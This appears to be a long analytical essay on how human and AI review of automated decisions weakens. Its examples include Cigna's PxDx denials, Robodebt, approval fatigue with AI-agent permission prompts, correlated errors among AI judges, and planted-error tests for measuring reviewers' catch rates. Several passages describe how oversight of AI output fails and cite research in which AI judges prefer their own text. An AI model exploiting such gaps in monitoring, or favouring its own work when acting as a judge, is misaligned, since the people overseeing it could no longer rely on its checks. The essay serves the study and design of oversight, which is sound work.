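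Reviewing 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. ProPublica later found that Cigna's productivity dashboards for early 2022 listed four minutes for a prior authorisation, which is a decision made before treatment on whether to pay for it. The same claims would have taken 20,000 hours at that pace, or about 60 doctors working full time for two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each denial by hand would mean hiring many more doctors and would be inefficient.

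PxDx is more than a decade old and does not use a language model, but it is relevant here because the doctor's role was to sign after a computer had in effect decided the claim.

Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes a company statement saying that the review takes place only after treatment, that most patients pay nothing extra even if Cigna denies a claim, and that PxDx is an industry-standard process "not powered by AI or an algorithm". Cigna (2025) also denied in court that PxDx is an "algorithm".

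Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*. The patients' insurance plans required a medical director to decide whether care was medically necessary. The judge wrote that Cigna's reading would let an algorithm decide as long as a medical director "pushes the button", and he found that this conflicted with the plain language of the plan. He added that, by the patients' account, doctors spent 1.2 seconds on a request, which was too little time even to oversee the algorithm.

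At that stage the judge had to take the patients' allegations as true, so the order does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. The judge sided with Cigna on some points, dismissing the claims for unpaid benefits and finding that PxDx had not handled the insurance claims of three of the six patients.

Two patients remain as plaintiffs in the lawsuit against Cigna, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which the two sides filed in August. By then, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The sides proposed that the patients have until 29 October 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of a larger group. The trial date is 30 November 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

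### A doctor under pressure to work faster

Debby Day, a Cigna doctor, says she kept checking cases and got into trouble for it (*A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, Rucker and Armstrong, 2024). She describes reading the medical records, the guidelines and sometimes the research for cases that nurses had marked for denial or were unsure about. She found files with the wrong name, body part or disease. In one, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn baby, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day's correction prevented an almost certain denial.

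Day cleared fewer cases than many of her colleagues. She says her bosses told her in late 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job, and that some colleagues kept pace by denying requests quickly. Cigna said it did not use the productivity scores to track individual doctors, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. Cigna also said the four minutes shown on the dashboard was the average time its doctors took, while Day and others said it was the most they should spend.

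This is mainly one former employee's account. If it is accurate, Day lacked neither attention nor skill. Her count of finished cases reflected the time she spent on the newborn's file but not the denial she had prevented.

### Permission requests from AI agents

Many AI agents ask users for permission before certain steps, such as running a command or changing a file. Users who answer these requests repeatedly can develop what Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

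The capacity condition also applies to approval requests. If an agent asks for permission 60 times an hour and each request takes a minute to understand, the user has no time for anything else. Careful reading also delays the work immediately, because the agent waits for an answer, while the harm from a bad approval comes later, if at all.

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, expects people who repeatedly approve AI agents' actions to do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly" a poor one. Hembree (2026) quotes him in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* and points out that Amazon sells services for running AI agents and would benefit if customers dropped manual approval. Brandwine bases his view on his experience and on comparisons with hospital alarms, and he gives no measurements.

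The best sign of whether approval has become a formality is how many of the harmful requests the user refused. The approval rate alone can't show this, because a user who approves 95% of requests may be clicking without reading, or may have an agent whose requests are reasonable 95% of the time.

### When it makes sense to check less

It can be reasonable to stop checking a reliable tool. In Lijo's model, once the error rate is below a threshold, q†, any checking wastes time that the reviewer could put to better use. But the office has to know that the rate is that low before it stops checking.

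An office can be 95% confident of this after thoroughly checking about 3/q† letters and finding no errors. For a q† of 0.85%, that is 352 letters. This audit needs more than the usual eight minutes a letter, because a reviewer who misses one error in five can easily report a falsely clean result. At κ = 5, catching 99% of errors takes 23 minutes a letter, so the audit would take about 135 hours, or roughly a month's work for one reviewer.

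That is feasible, but the test is strict. An AI that gets 0.5% of letters wrong is good enough to go unchecked, yet it would write 352 letters in a row without an error only about one time in six. The result also applies only to the kind of letter audited and the version of the tool that wrote it.

In Lijo's experiment, skipping the review would have been the right decision. The drafting AI made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, and at the prices in the instructions, 67 error-free briefs would have been enough to justify skipping the review.

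This reasoning assumes that whoever decides how long to check considers all the harm a missed error does. A reviewer whose bonus depends on speed may consider almost none of it. If missing an error takes less of the reviewer's time than repairing it would, the reviewer does best by not checking at all, whatever the error rate.

An organisation can have the same incentive. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal against a PxDx denial. Suppose the same share of the claims office's customers appealed against wrong refusals, and each appeal took the office 600 minutes. The office would spend an average of 30 minutes on each wrong refusal, and q† would rise from 0.85% to 25%. It would save time by not checking refusals as long as fewer than a quarter of them were wrong, while the 95% of wrongly refused customers who didn't appeal went without their money.

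Cigna made a calculation of this kind in 2014, when it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. In a company presentation, it estimated that the change would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million. It acknowledged that patients might have to pay more themselves, and it added the test. Some of those denials may have been right, since Muney said the list was meant to stop payment for unnecessary or harmful care. But patients who think a denial is wrong have to decide whether a few hundred dollars is worth an appeal.

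Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to cover his $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test, which had found a deficiency.

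## How reduced scrutiny lets errors multiply

An office that checks less carefully usually records fewer errors, because it can record only the ones it finds. Suppose AI now drafts the claims office's letters and makes 200 errors a month, as many as the staff used to make. If the reviewers' catch rate falls from 80% to 20%, the number of errors they miss each month rises from 40 to 160, while the number in the office's log falls from 160 to 40.

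### An error log that improves as checks get worse

A manager who sees that logged errors have fallen by three quarters since the office bought the AI may conclude that the AI writes better letters than the staff did. The manager could be right, since the log would also show 40 errors if the AI had cut the total to 50 and the reviewers still caught 80% of them.

| | Errors made | Catch rate | Errors in the log | Escaped errors |
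|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 200 | 80% | 160 | 40 |
| Better drafts, same review | 50 | 80% | 40 | 10 |
| Same drafts, weaker review | 200 | 20% | 40 | 160 |
| Same drafts, weaker review, five times the claims | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 800 |

The log contains 40 errors whether the drafts got better or the review got worse, but 16 times as many errors go uncaught if the review got worse.

Encouraged by the log, the insurer may send the claims of four other offices through the same AI and the same kind of review. Then 800 errors escape each month, 20 times as many as before the AI. The log shows 200 errors, only a quarter more than before from five times as many claims, so errors found per 1,000 claims have dropped from 16 to 4. Naito argues more generally that undetected errors rise with volume, while an institution gets feedback only from the errors it observes. A manager who relies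 on the log might reasonably decide that the office has too many reviewers.

### One mistake on every similar claim

Suppose the insurer introduces a clause that covers undamaged kitchen cupboards if they match damaged ones, and 300 claims a month depend on it. Twenty handlers share these claims, and each has a 5% chance of misunderstanding the clause. On average, one of them does and gets 15 claims wrong. An AI that handles all 300 claims and has the same 5% chance of misunderstanding the clause also gets 15 wrong on average, but it gets either none of them wrong or all of them.

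The handler's mistake is easier to notice because the other 19 handlers apply the clause differently, so a reviewer who reads letters from several of them will see two answers to the same question. If the AI refuses to pay for matching cupboards in all 300 letters, the letters are consistent and the refusals look like company policy.

A reviewer who accepts the AI's reading of the clause in the first letter will probably accept it in the other 299 as well, so the extra chances to catch the mistake help less than they would if each were independent. With an independent 20% chance on each letter, reviewers would almost certainly catch it within a few days.

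### Errors that later steps treat as fact

Suppose the AI mistakes damage from a burst pipe for gradual damage, and the insurer refuses the claim. The customer's record shows a refusal for poor maintenance, so a pricing model raises the premium at renewal. When a storm damages the roof a year later, the AI's summary of the file mentions a history of poor maintenance, and the handler has no obvious reason to reopen the old claim. If the insurer trains its next model on past decisions, the training data will include the refusal as a correct decision.

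Later checks are poor at finding an inherited error because they often compare new work with the record that contains it. A reviewer who checks the roof summary against the customer's record will find that the two agree.

Wang and colleagues traced this kind of inheritance in 95 failed runs by AI agents. The typical mistake entered 18% of the way through a run, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. In 31% of the runs, something flagged a problem, but no response removed the faulty information or plan. Resetting the agent to its state just before the mistake would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

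People also build on each other's errors. Naito gives the example of a 2020 paper whose data nobody could verify. The World Health Organization suspended tests of hydroxychloroquine in a large trial because of the paper, which was retracted only later.

### The cost of late discovery

The total number of wrong claims is roughly the number that get past review each month multiplied by the number of months until the office finds and stops the error. If 40 get past review each month for three months, the office has 120 wrong claims to correct. If 800 get past each month for a year, it has 9,600, which is 80 times as many. Weaker review multiplies the total by four, higher volume by five and the longer delay by four.

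Some errors keep doing harm until somebody corrects them, such as a wrong entry that raises a customer's premium every month. If *r* new errors of this kind go unnoticed each month for *T* months, customers together spend about *r* × *T*²/2 months with an uncorrected error, so doubling *T* quadruples the harm.

A weak review also makes the delay longer. Suppose the office investigates a repeated mistake once its reviewers have caught it *k* times. With a catch rate of *d*, they miss (1 − *d*)/*d* cases for each one they catch, so the number that escape before the investigation is about

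*k* × (1 − *d*)/*d*

If *k* is five, about one case escapes at a catch rate of 80%, and 20 escape at 20%. The volume of claims doesn't appear in the formula, because a busier office makes the mistake more often but also catches it sooner. The calculation assumes that the reviewers' misses are independent and that somebody notices the five catches have the same cause. An office that only corrects each letter may never notice the shared cause.

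### Australia's Robodebt scheme

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme popularly known as Robodebt to recover welfare benefits it believed it had overpaid. The scheme used rule-based automation, not modern AI, as the lawyer Raymond Sun notes in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. But it removed a human judgment from routine work and then repeated one mistake across hundreds of thousands of cases. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated the scheme, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview from its findings.

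The Department of Human Services had long compared the income people on benefits declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. A mismatch did not prove an overpayment, so compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, focusing on the largest discrepancies and the most likely overpayments. An officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if the mismatch remained unexplained, required the employer to provide more specific payment details. The department could claim a debt only after these checks.

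Robodebt replaced the officer's inquiry with an instruction for people to explain the mismatch themselves online. If they didn't respond, or confirmed the employer's figure, the system spread the income evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year. But by law, a person's benefit depended on what they actually earned in each fortnight.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half. The system would spread the income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. It would then calculate a debt as if the person had earned that amount while on benefits, even if every declaration had been correct.

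Many people never had a real chance to correct the figure. Some letters went to addresses that were years out of date, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact. The department left its compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would respond online, because the expected savings depended on using fewer staff. Those who went online and confirmed their annual income got no warning that the system would average it. By 27 January 2017, according to the department's figures, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

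In September 2016 the department expanded from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week. Before that, its officers had reviewed that many files in a year. Warnings about averaging had begun almost two years before the expansion.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers say averaging may not be consistent with the law | The proposal to Cabinet doesn't mention averaging and says no new law is needed |
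| December 2016 to January 2017 | The press and the Australian Council of Social Service describe wrong debts | The department pauses the online system for improvements, then resumes it with averaging |
| Several years | Tribunal members set aside debts because averaging alone does not prove them | The department recalculates those debts and goes on averaging in other cases |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice says averaging is not permissible | Nobody finalises the advice or acts on it |
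| March 2019 | Government lawyers find no legal basis for averaging in a court case | The department recalculates that debt and seeks the Solicitor-General's advice |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General says averaged income alone cannot support a debt | In November, the government stops raising debts on that basis alone |

The tribunal cases show how an office can keep finding an error without stopping it. The department treated each successful appeal as a mistake in one person's file, although the same rule had caused all the mistakes. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, which made them easier to ignore.

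Ministers also inherited an error from the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the government. In April 2017 he reported that Robodebt's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was legal. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had intentionally misled colleagues while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared in 2015. The Commission concluded that there was not enough admissible evidence to prove a crime.

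In 2020 the government announced that it would refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people, or roughly A$2,000 each, and write off another A$1.751 billion in debts. Some of these people may have been overpaid, but averaging could not establish by how much.

The public learned of the wrong debts about three months after the full launch, but the government took almost three more years to stop them. A calculation of harm therefore has to count the time until the error stops, even if somebody has known about it for years.

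Automation was only partly responsible, since political pressure for savings and the officials' dishonesty also kept the scheme going. In 2015 the department had also run a manual version, in which staff handled the cases but still based debts on the tax-office figure if the recipient did not respond. Returning staff to the process would have prevented the wrong debts only if they also asked what the recipient had earned in each fortnight.

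### When a machine's mistake is easier to fix

Human errors can spread just as widely. One wrong sentence in a training manual could lead all 20 handlers to misread the cupboard clause. A machine's repeated error is also easier to correct. Once the insurer knows about it, staff can fix the tool and search for every claim that involved the clause, whereas they might have to reread every claim to find the scattered mistakes of 20 handlers.

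Robodebt partly supports this argument. The same averaging rule applied in every case, which presumably helped the government work out whom to refund. The Royal Commission also recommended that the government give independent experts access to the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. An expert with that access could have found the flaw in averaging by reading the rule, without opening anyone's file.

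A language model is harder to correct in this way. It contains no readable rule about matching cupboards, and it may apply the clause wrongly in some claims and correctly in others. To trace the affected claims, the insurer would need to know which model and instructions produced each letter, and staff might still have to reread the letters. Correcting the records doesn't undo all the consequences, such as a loan a customer took out to replace a kitchen. Repairs can begin only after somebody finds the error, which takes longer when review is weak.

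### Adding an AI reviewer

The office could have a second AI check every letter, but this is useful only if the second AI catches errors that the first one misses. An AI reviewer can read the whole file without getting tired, and Lijo's reviewer corrected every planted error whose source it looked up.

Suppose two AI reviewers each catch 70% of the office's 200 monthly errors. If their misses are independent, 18 errors get past both of them (200 × 0.3 × 0.3). With correlated errors, more get through. The correlation between their misses, φ (phi), is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when the two reviewers miss exactly the same errors. For two reviewers with the same catch rate *d*, the share of errors that both miss is

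(1 − *d*)² + φ × *d* × (1 − *d*)

The second reviewer therefore catches only *d* × (1 − φ) of the errors that the first one missed.

| Correlation between misses (φ) | Errors that escape both | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 70% |
| 0.41 | 35 | 41% |
| 0.60 | 43 | 28% |
| 1 | 60 | 0% |

The two middle values come from Shi and colleagues, who found that errors had a correlation of 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between two models. Their study measured wrong answers to questions, so the correlation for missed errors in claims letters could be quite different. At these values, though, an AI would add less to another AI's review than an equally accurate person would.

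### Language models that make the same mistakes

Research has repeatedly found that language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. More accurate models made more similar errors, so better models may not solve the problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

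Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how little a larger panel of AI judges adds. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that a panel of *k* judges is worth:

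*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise that number above 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, almost the same as its best single member at 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

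Using judges from different companies hardly helped, since the three pairs of models with the most similar errors each came from two different developers. By the same measure, panels of people were equivalent to about twice as many independent votes as the models, though this comparison favours people because it treats their majority view as the right answer. Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, but even on the sentence pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

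A different type of AI may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with a cheaper and faster kind of AI judge, and reports that the language models repeated nearly all of one such judge's confident errors. An office that relies on disagreement between AIs to flag errors can also miss some that the AIs share. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that a shared error leaves no contradiction to detect if it is consistent with the rest of the models' output.

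An AI reviewer may also be biased towards its own work. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* cites 2024 research by Panickssery and colleagues in which AI judges preferred their own text. That preference does the most harm where the AI's work is worse than a person's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees. Choosing between two pieces of work is different from looking for a wrong date in a letter, but an insurer that let an AI choose between its own letter and a handler's correction might lose some of the corrections.

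### Where AI reviewers do help

A second AI reviewer is less useful when it shares the first one's errors, but it still helps. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by one AI model. Two reviews by that same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by a leading model from another developer found 56.7%.

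The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the outside model, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than from its being a different model. Song also lacked the raw output of the same-model reviews, which makes their results harder to verify. Even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the planted errors.

AI can also catch people's mistakes. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. One scientist directed a team of AI agents that ran the X-ray instrument, analysed the measurements and chose where to measure next. When the scientist gave the wrong data folder, the lead agent noticed. The agents also found that a value from the scientist was wrong by a factor of ten, and that a stated distance to the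 detector did not match the calibration data.

The scientist caught errors that the agents had missed. In one case, the lead agent had confirmed that the instrument could move in steps as small as 0.01 mm. The scientist saw from a plot that the measurements were still 0.05 mm apart. The setting was correct, but the program wasn't applying it properly. Another agent then fixed the code.

In the three experiments, 59% to 68% of corrections involved more than one participant in making, noticing or fixing the error. The agents often worked from code and logs, while the scientist checked whether the results made physical sense. A claims office could divide the work similarly, with an AI checking every figure in a letter against the invoices while a handler calls the plumber.

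Naito objects that an AI verifier must itself be verified. So must a human reviewer, and in either case the office needs to know what share of the errors missed by the first check are caught by the second. The X-ray study can't provide that figure. It covers one scientist and one system of agents, with no comparison group. Its audit counts only errors that somebody corrected, so it would omit any mistake that neither the scientist nor any agent noticed, just as the claims office's log omits escaped errors.

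## How to detect lost judgment before failures appear

An error log can't show which errors reviewers miss, but other routine records, such as review times, sometimes show early signs of lost judgment. To measure the share of errors reviewers catch, the office has to identify which judgments to test, then test reviewers on errors it already knows about.

### A map of judgment points

A map of judgment points lists each step on the process chart, what someone used to decide there, an error that decision could expose, and who makes the decision now. The claims office's map might look like this.

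| Step | What someone used to decide | Error this could expose | Who decides it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triaging | Whether the claim is routine | A photograph taken before the reported date | AI, except for the claims it flags |
| Summarising | Which documents matter | Two repair quotes for different rooms | AI |
| Drafting | Which clause settles the claim | A clause that a later amendment removed | AI, while the handler edits the wording |
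| Reviewing | Whether the file supports the letter | An excess deducted twice | The reviewer, if they open the file |
| Escalating | Whether anything about the claim is odd | An invoice from a builder who has closed down | Nobody, unless a rule covers it |
| Approving | Whether the payment is justified | A payment for a house the customer has sold | A manager who sees only the letter |

Staff will know more about this than the office's manual records. A manager can take 100 errors that the office corrected before it bought the AI, and ask who noticed each one and what they were doing at the time. To fill in the last column, somebody can sit with handlers and reviewers through a few dozen claims and note what they open before they decide. An entry of "Nobody" in that column shows where to test first. It isn't necessarily a fault, because the AI may make so few errors that a check isn't worth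 doing.

### A baseline from before the AI

The best time to measure catch rates, review times and escalations is before the office starts using the AI, because nobody can measure the old way of working once it has ended. The office also needs to know how many errors its finished letters contain.

Lijo proposes auditing finished work done with and without AI, using an auditor who doesn't know which is which. The audit shows how many extra errors per task get through with AI, and timing the tasks shows how many minutes AI saves. Dividing the minutes saved by the extra errors gives the break-even time for fixing an error. In Lijo's example, a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks, so it is worth using only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to fix (18 ÷ 0.03). An auditor who misses the same share of errors in both groups will understate the difference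 but can't create one.

An office that already uses AI can still give a random sample of claims to handlers who work without it. Comparing their work with AI-assisted work shows how well current staff do unaided, which may be worse than they did before the AI if they have lost practice.

Audits of finished work have to be large, because most letters are correct. Suppose escaped errors rose from 40 to 160 per 10,000 letters. An auditor would need to check about 1,100 letters from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

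### The override rate

The override rate is the share of AI outputs that a person changes or rejects. Many offices can get it from their software, but a low rate can mean that the AI is accurate or that the reviewer isn't checking.

| | Letters changed | Of these, actually wrong | Override rate | Override accuracy | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 20 | 16 | 2% | 80% | 80% |
| Reviewer B | 20 | 2 | 2% | 10% | 10% |
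| Reviewer C | 2 | 2 | 0.2% | 100% | 10% |

A and B have the same override rate, but A catches eight times as many errors. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), a proposal for measuring how companies use AI, reports that researchers pair the override rate with override accuracy, which here means the share of changes that were justified. Override accuracy would reveal B's unjustified changes but not the 18 errors C missed, because both of the changes C made were right. To calculate a catch rate, the office has to know about the errors that nobody corrected.

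Even the simple rate may be unavailable. *Adoption Telemetry* points out that software often doesn't link a person's later action to the AI output it replaced. The claims office would have to keep every original draft to see what its reviewers changed.

High override rates are just as ambiguous. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug interaction alerts. At one hospital, staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review classified 92% of them as clinically insignificant. A doctor there who overrode 92% of alerts might have judged every one correctly or dismissed them without considering them. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* lists duplicate messages and known exceptions among the good reasons for an override, and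 advises managers not to rely on a single rate.

How often experts revise their own ratings after seeing an AI's can reveal almost nothing about their ability to spot its errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and checked an AI's ratings of them, some of which the researchers had made wrong on purpose. The experts disagreed with 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the correct ones, so they could partly tell them apart. Yet they revised their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

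### Review times, edits and opened files

A short review is a more useful warning sign when reviewers' managers know how hard the case was. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for review times that don't increase with the complexity of the work. A reviewer who spends four minutes on both a six-page file and a sixty-page file is probably not reading the longer one. But reviews can also get shorter for good reasons, such as when the tool starts linking each sentence to its source, and long review times may include breaks.

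The number of edits is a poor measure of judgment unless the office separates changes of wording from changes of substance. A reviewer who softens the tone of every refusal will make many edits but may never question a decision. The claims office could count only changes to the sum, the clause or the outcome.

Records of which documents a reviewer opened are more direct evidence of judgment, because a reviewer who never opened the file can't have compared the letter with it. But these records don't show whether the reviewer read the document, and some errors are visible in the letter alone. Mitchell and colleagues also propose tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise.

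The claims office should also count separately the claims that staff escalated when no rule required it. If an AI must escalate every claim above £20,000, the total number of escalations can stay level while staff stop raising doubts of their own. A fall in the separate count is worth investigating, but it could also mean that fewer strange claims came in.

Written reasons can help if they cover approvals as well as rejections. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking for a reason when the reviewer agrees with the AI, and auditing a sample of those agreements. A reason such as "the plumber dates the leak to 14 March" is easy to check against the file, unlike "letter looks fine". AI can write either kind of reason, so somebody still has to read the cases. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining rejection rates, reasons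 and review times with a close reading of individual cases. It adds that few appeals may mean only that people don't know how to appeal or are afraid to.

### An experiment with hidden defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) compared several of these signals with the errors that 36 programmers caught. Each programmer completed six short Python tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the task's automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in two. The researchers had told the programmers that the checks covered only basic functions.

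The programmers fixed the hidden defect in 28 (39%) of the 71 usable tasks that contained one. After each task, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained (79%), they gave a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first three tasks was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't, so their confidence was almost useless as a warning of a missed defect.

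Time spent on the task was a better signal. The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes presumably went to repairing the code, so the figures don't show how long a careful check takes.

The programmers' ratings of their own thoroughness were informative only when compared with the same programmer's usual rating. Comparing ratings between programmers did not show who had checked more. Sixteen programmers caught only one of the two hidden defects, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. They gave these ratings afterwards, so finding the defect may have raised them.

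Programmers who fixed a defect spent 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. Typing speed and mouse movements did not differ between the two groups, and neither eye movements nor heart measurements reliably told them apart. An employer whose software counts time without typing as idleness would give low scores to some of its most careful reviewers.

### Where the programmers' checks failed

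Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far each check got. Almost every programmer did more than the required check, but many of these extra efforts could not have revealed the defect.

| Stage reached | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some additional check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Got a result that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

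The programmers fixed two more defects without going through these stages. In five tasks, a result in front of them exposed the defect, but they did not realise what it meant.

One task was to work out a member's balance from a list of charges and refunds, and the agent's code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work might not have revealed this. A programmer who tried one charge with an equal refund would have seen the error at once, because the balance should have been zero. In the claims office, comparing the letter with the summary is like rerunning the example. Activity logs would have recorded an additional check in 65 of the 71 tasks, nearly twice the number in which the check could have worked.

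When a hidden defect came straight after a visible failure, the programmers fixed 12 of 24 (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed one of 11 (9%). A visible failure may therefore make people more alert, but very briefly. However, the 11 tasks came from only six people, and overall the programmers fixed about the same share of hidden defects after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%). If the effect is real, an office that tests its reviewers the morning after a well-publicised mistake will overestimate how many errors they normally catch.

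The success rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. Between the two sets, the researchers showed the programmers how their first solutions had done, and one programmer reported suspecting a trap as a result. Practice may also have helped. The programmers made additional checks about as often as before, but the checks were better targeted.

These were short laboratory tasks with low stakes, so the 39% wouldn't apply to a software company, let alone a claims office. The rate also depended heavily on the defects. The programmers fixed 8% of those in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest. Programmers who described themselves as advanced fixed 57%, compared with 17% for beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

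### Threat Image Projection at airports

A planted error is a known error that somebody puts into the work to measure the catch rate. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and records whether the security officer spots it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that officers typically spot 80% to 90% of the projected items. At many airports, under EU rules, officers who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they go back to screening.

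The projected images also give officers practice and feedback, which they would otherwise almost never get because real weapons are so rare. This makes the score harder to interpret, because it comes from officers who see threats regularly, and people miss fewer targets when targets are common. An office that plants errors for a month and then stops can't assume the catch rate it measured will last.

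Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers judge 600 projected images from a European airport. After the researchers corrected for how they had chosen the images, 34% looked unrealistic in some way. For example, an item might cut through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse where no attacker would put it. The researchers concluded that the system still served its purpose. But an officer who learns to recognise the fakes can score well without getting better at finding a real gun.

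### Planted errors that are too easy

Artificial errors in documents and code can be easier to find than real ones. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve AI models reviewing computer hardware designs missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones in the same designs. The artificial bugs often changed a single visible symbol, while the real ones were in code that another AI had written to look right.

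Catch rates also depend on the kind and size of the planted errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The reviewers in both studies were AI models, so people might do better or worse. Still, an office that tests its staff only with altered sums will probably overestimate their catch rate, especially if its AI's summaries leave out more than they invent. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 29% of planted errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off.

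People may also treat a planted error differently from a natural one. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) put bugs into correct AI-written code for 917 programming students in New Zealand. The students more often fixed these bugs directly in the code, whereas they responded to the AI's natural failures by rewriting their request. But the natural failures often came from an unclear request, so the students may have been reacting to the kind of fault rather than to whether it was planted.

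### Secret tests in a crime laboratory

The Houston Forensic Science Center tests its analysts with invented cases that look like real police cases. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the center's quality staff submitted 973 of these between 2015 and 2018. Analysts completed 901 and recognised 51 as tests.

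Forensic laboratories also use declared tests, which analysts know are tests. These are easier to organise but may overstate the analysts' accuracy. In a 1977 national study, laboratories made more errors on samples disguised as ordinary cases than on samples they knew to be tests. *Blind testing in firearms* attributes inflated scores partly to people behaving differently when they know they are being tested. A claims office could expect the same change in behaviour from a reviewer who opens a letter labelled "training exercise".

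The staff in Houston put much of their work into making the fake cases look ordinary. Before starting, they studied the packaging, the wording of requests and the types of offence in real submissions. They invent names and addresses, and police officers have agreed to let them send requests in the officers' names. They also keep the fake cases out of the wrong records. For fingerprint tests, for example, they use only property and non-violent crimes, because analysts search for those prints in a local database and do not enter them in the state or federal one.

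### A procedure for planting errors

The claims office could adapt the Houston approach to its own letters.

1. **Agree the rules with staff.** Managers tell reviewers that planted errors will appear, who will see the results and what the office may use them for, but not when or where. Reviewers consent to the programme and not to each test. Some countries also require the employer to consult staff representatives.
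2. **Put someone outside the review team in charge.** Houston's quality staff are separate from the laboratory sections and report to the executive management. A review manager who picked the errors would have a reason to pick easy ones.
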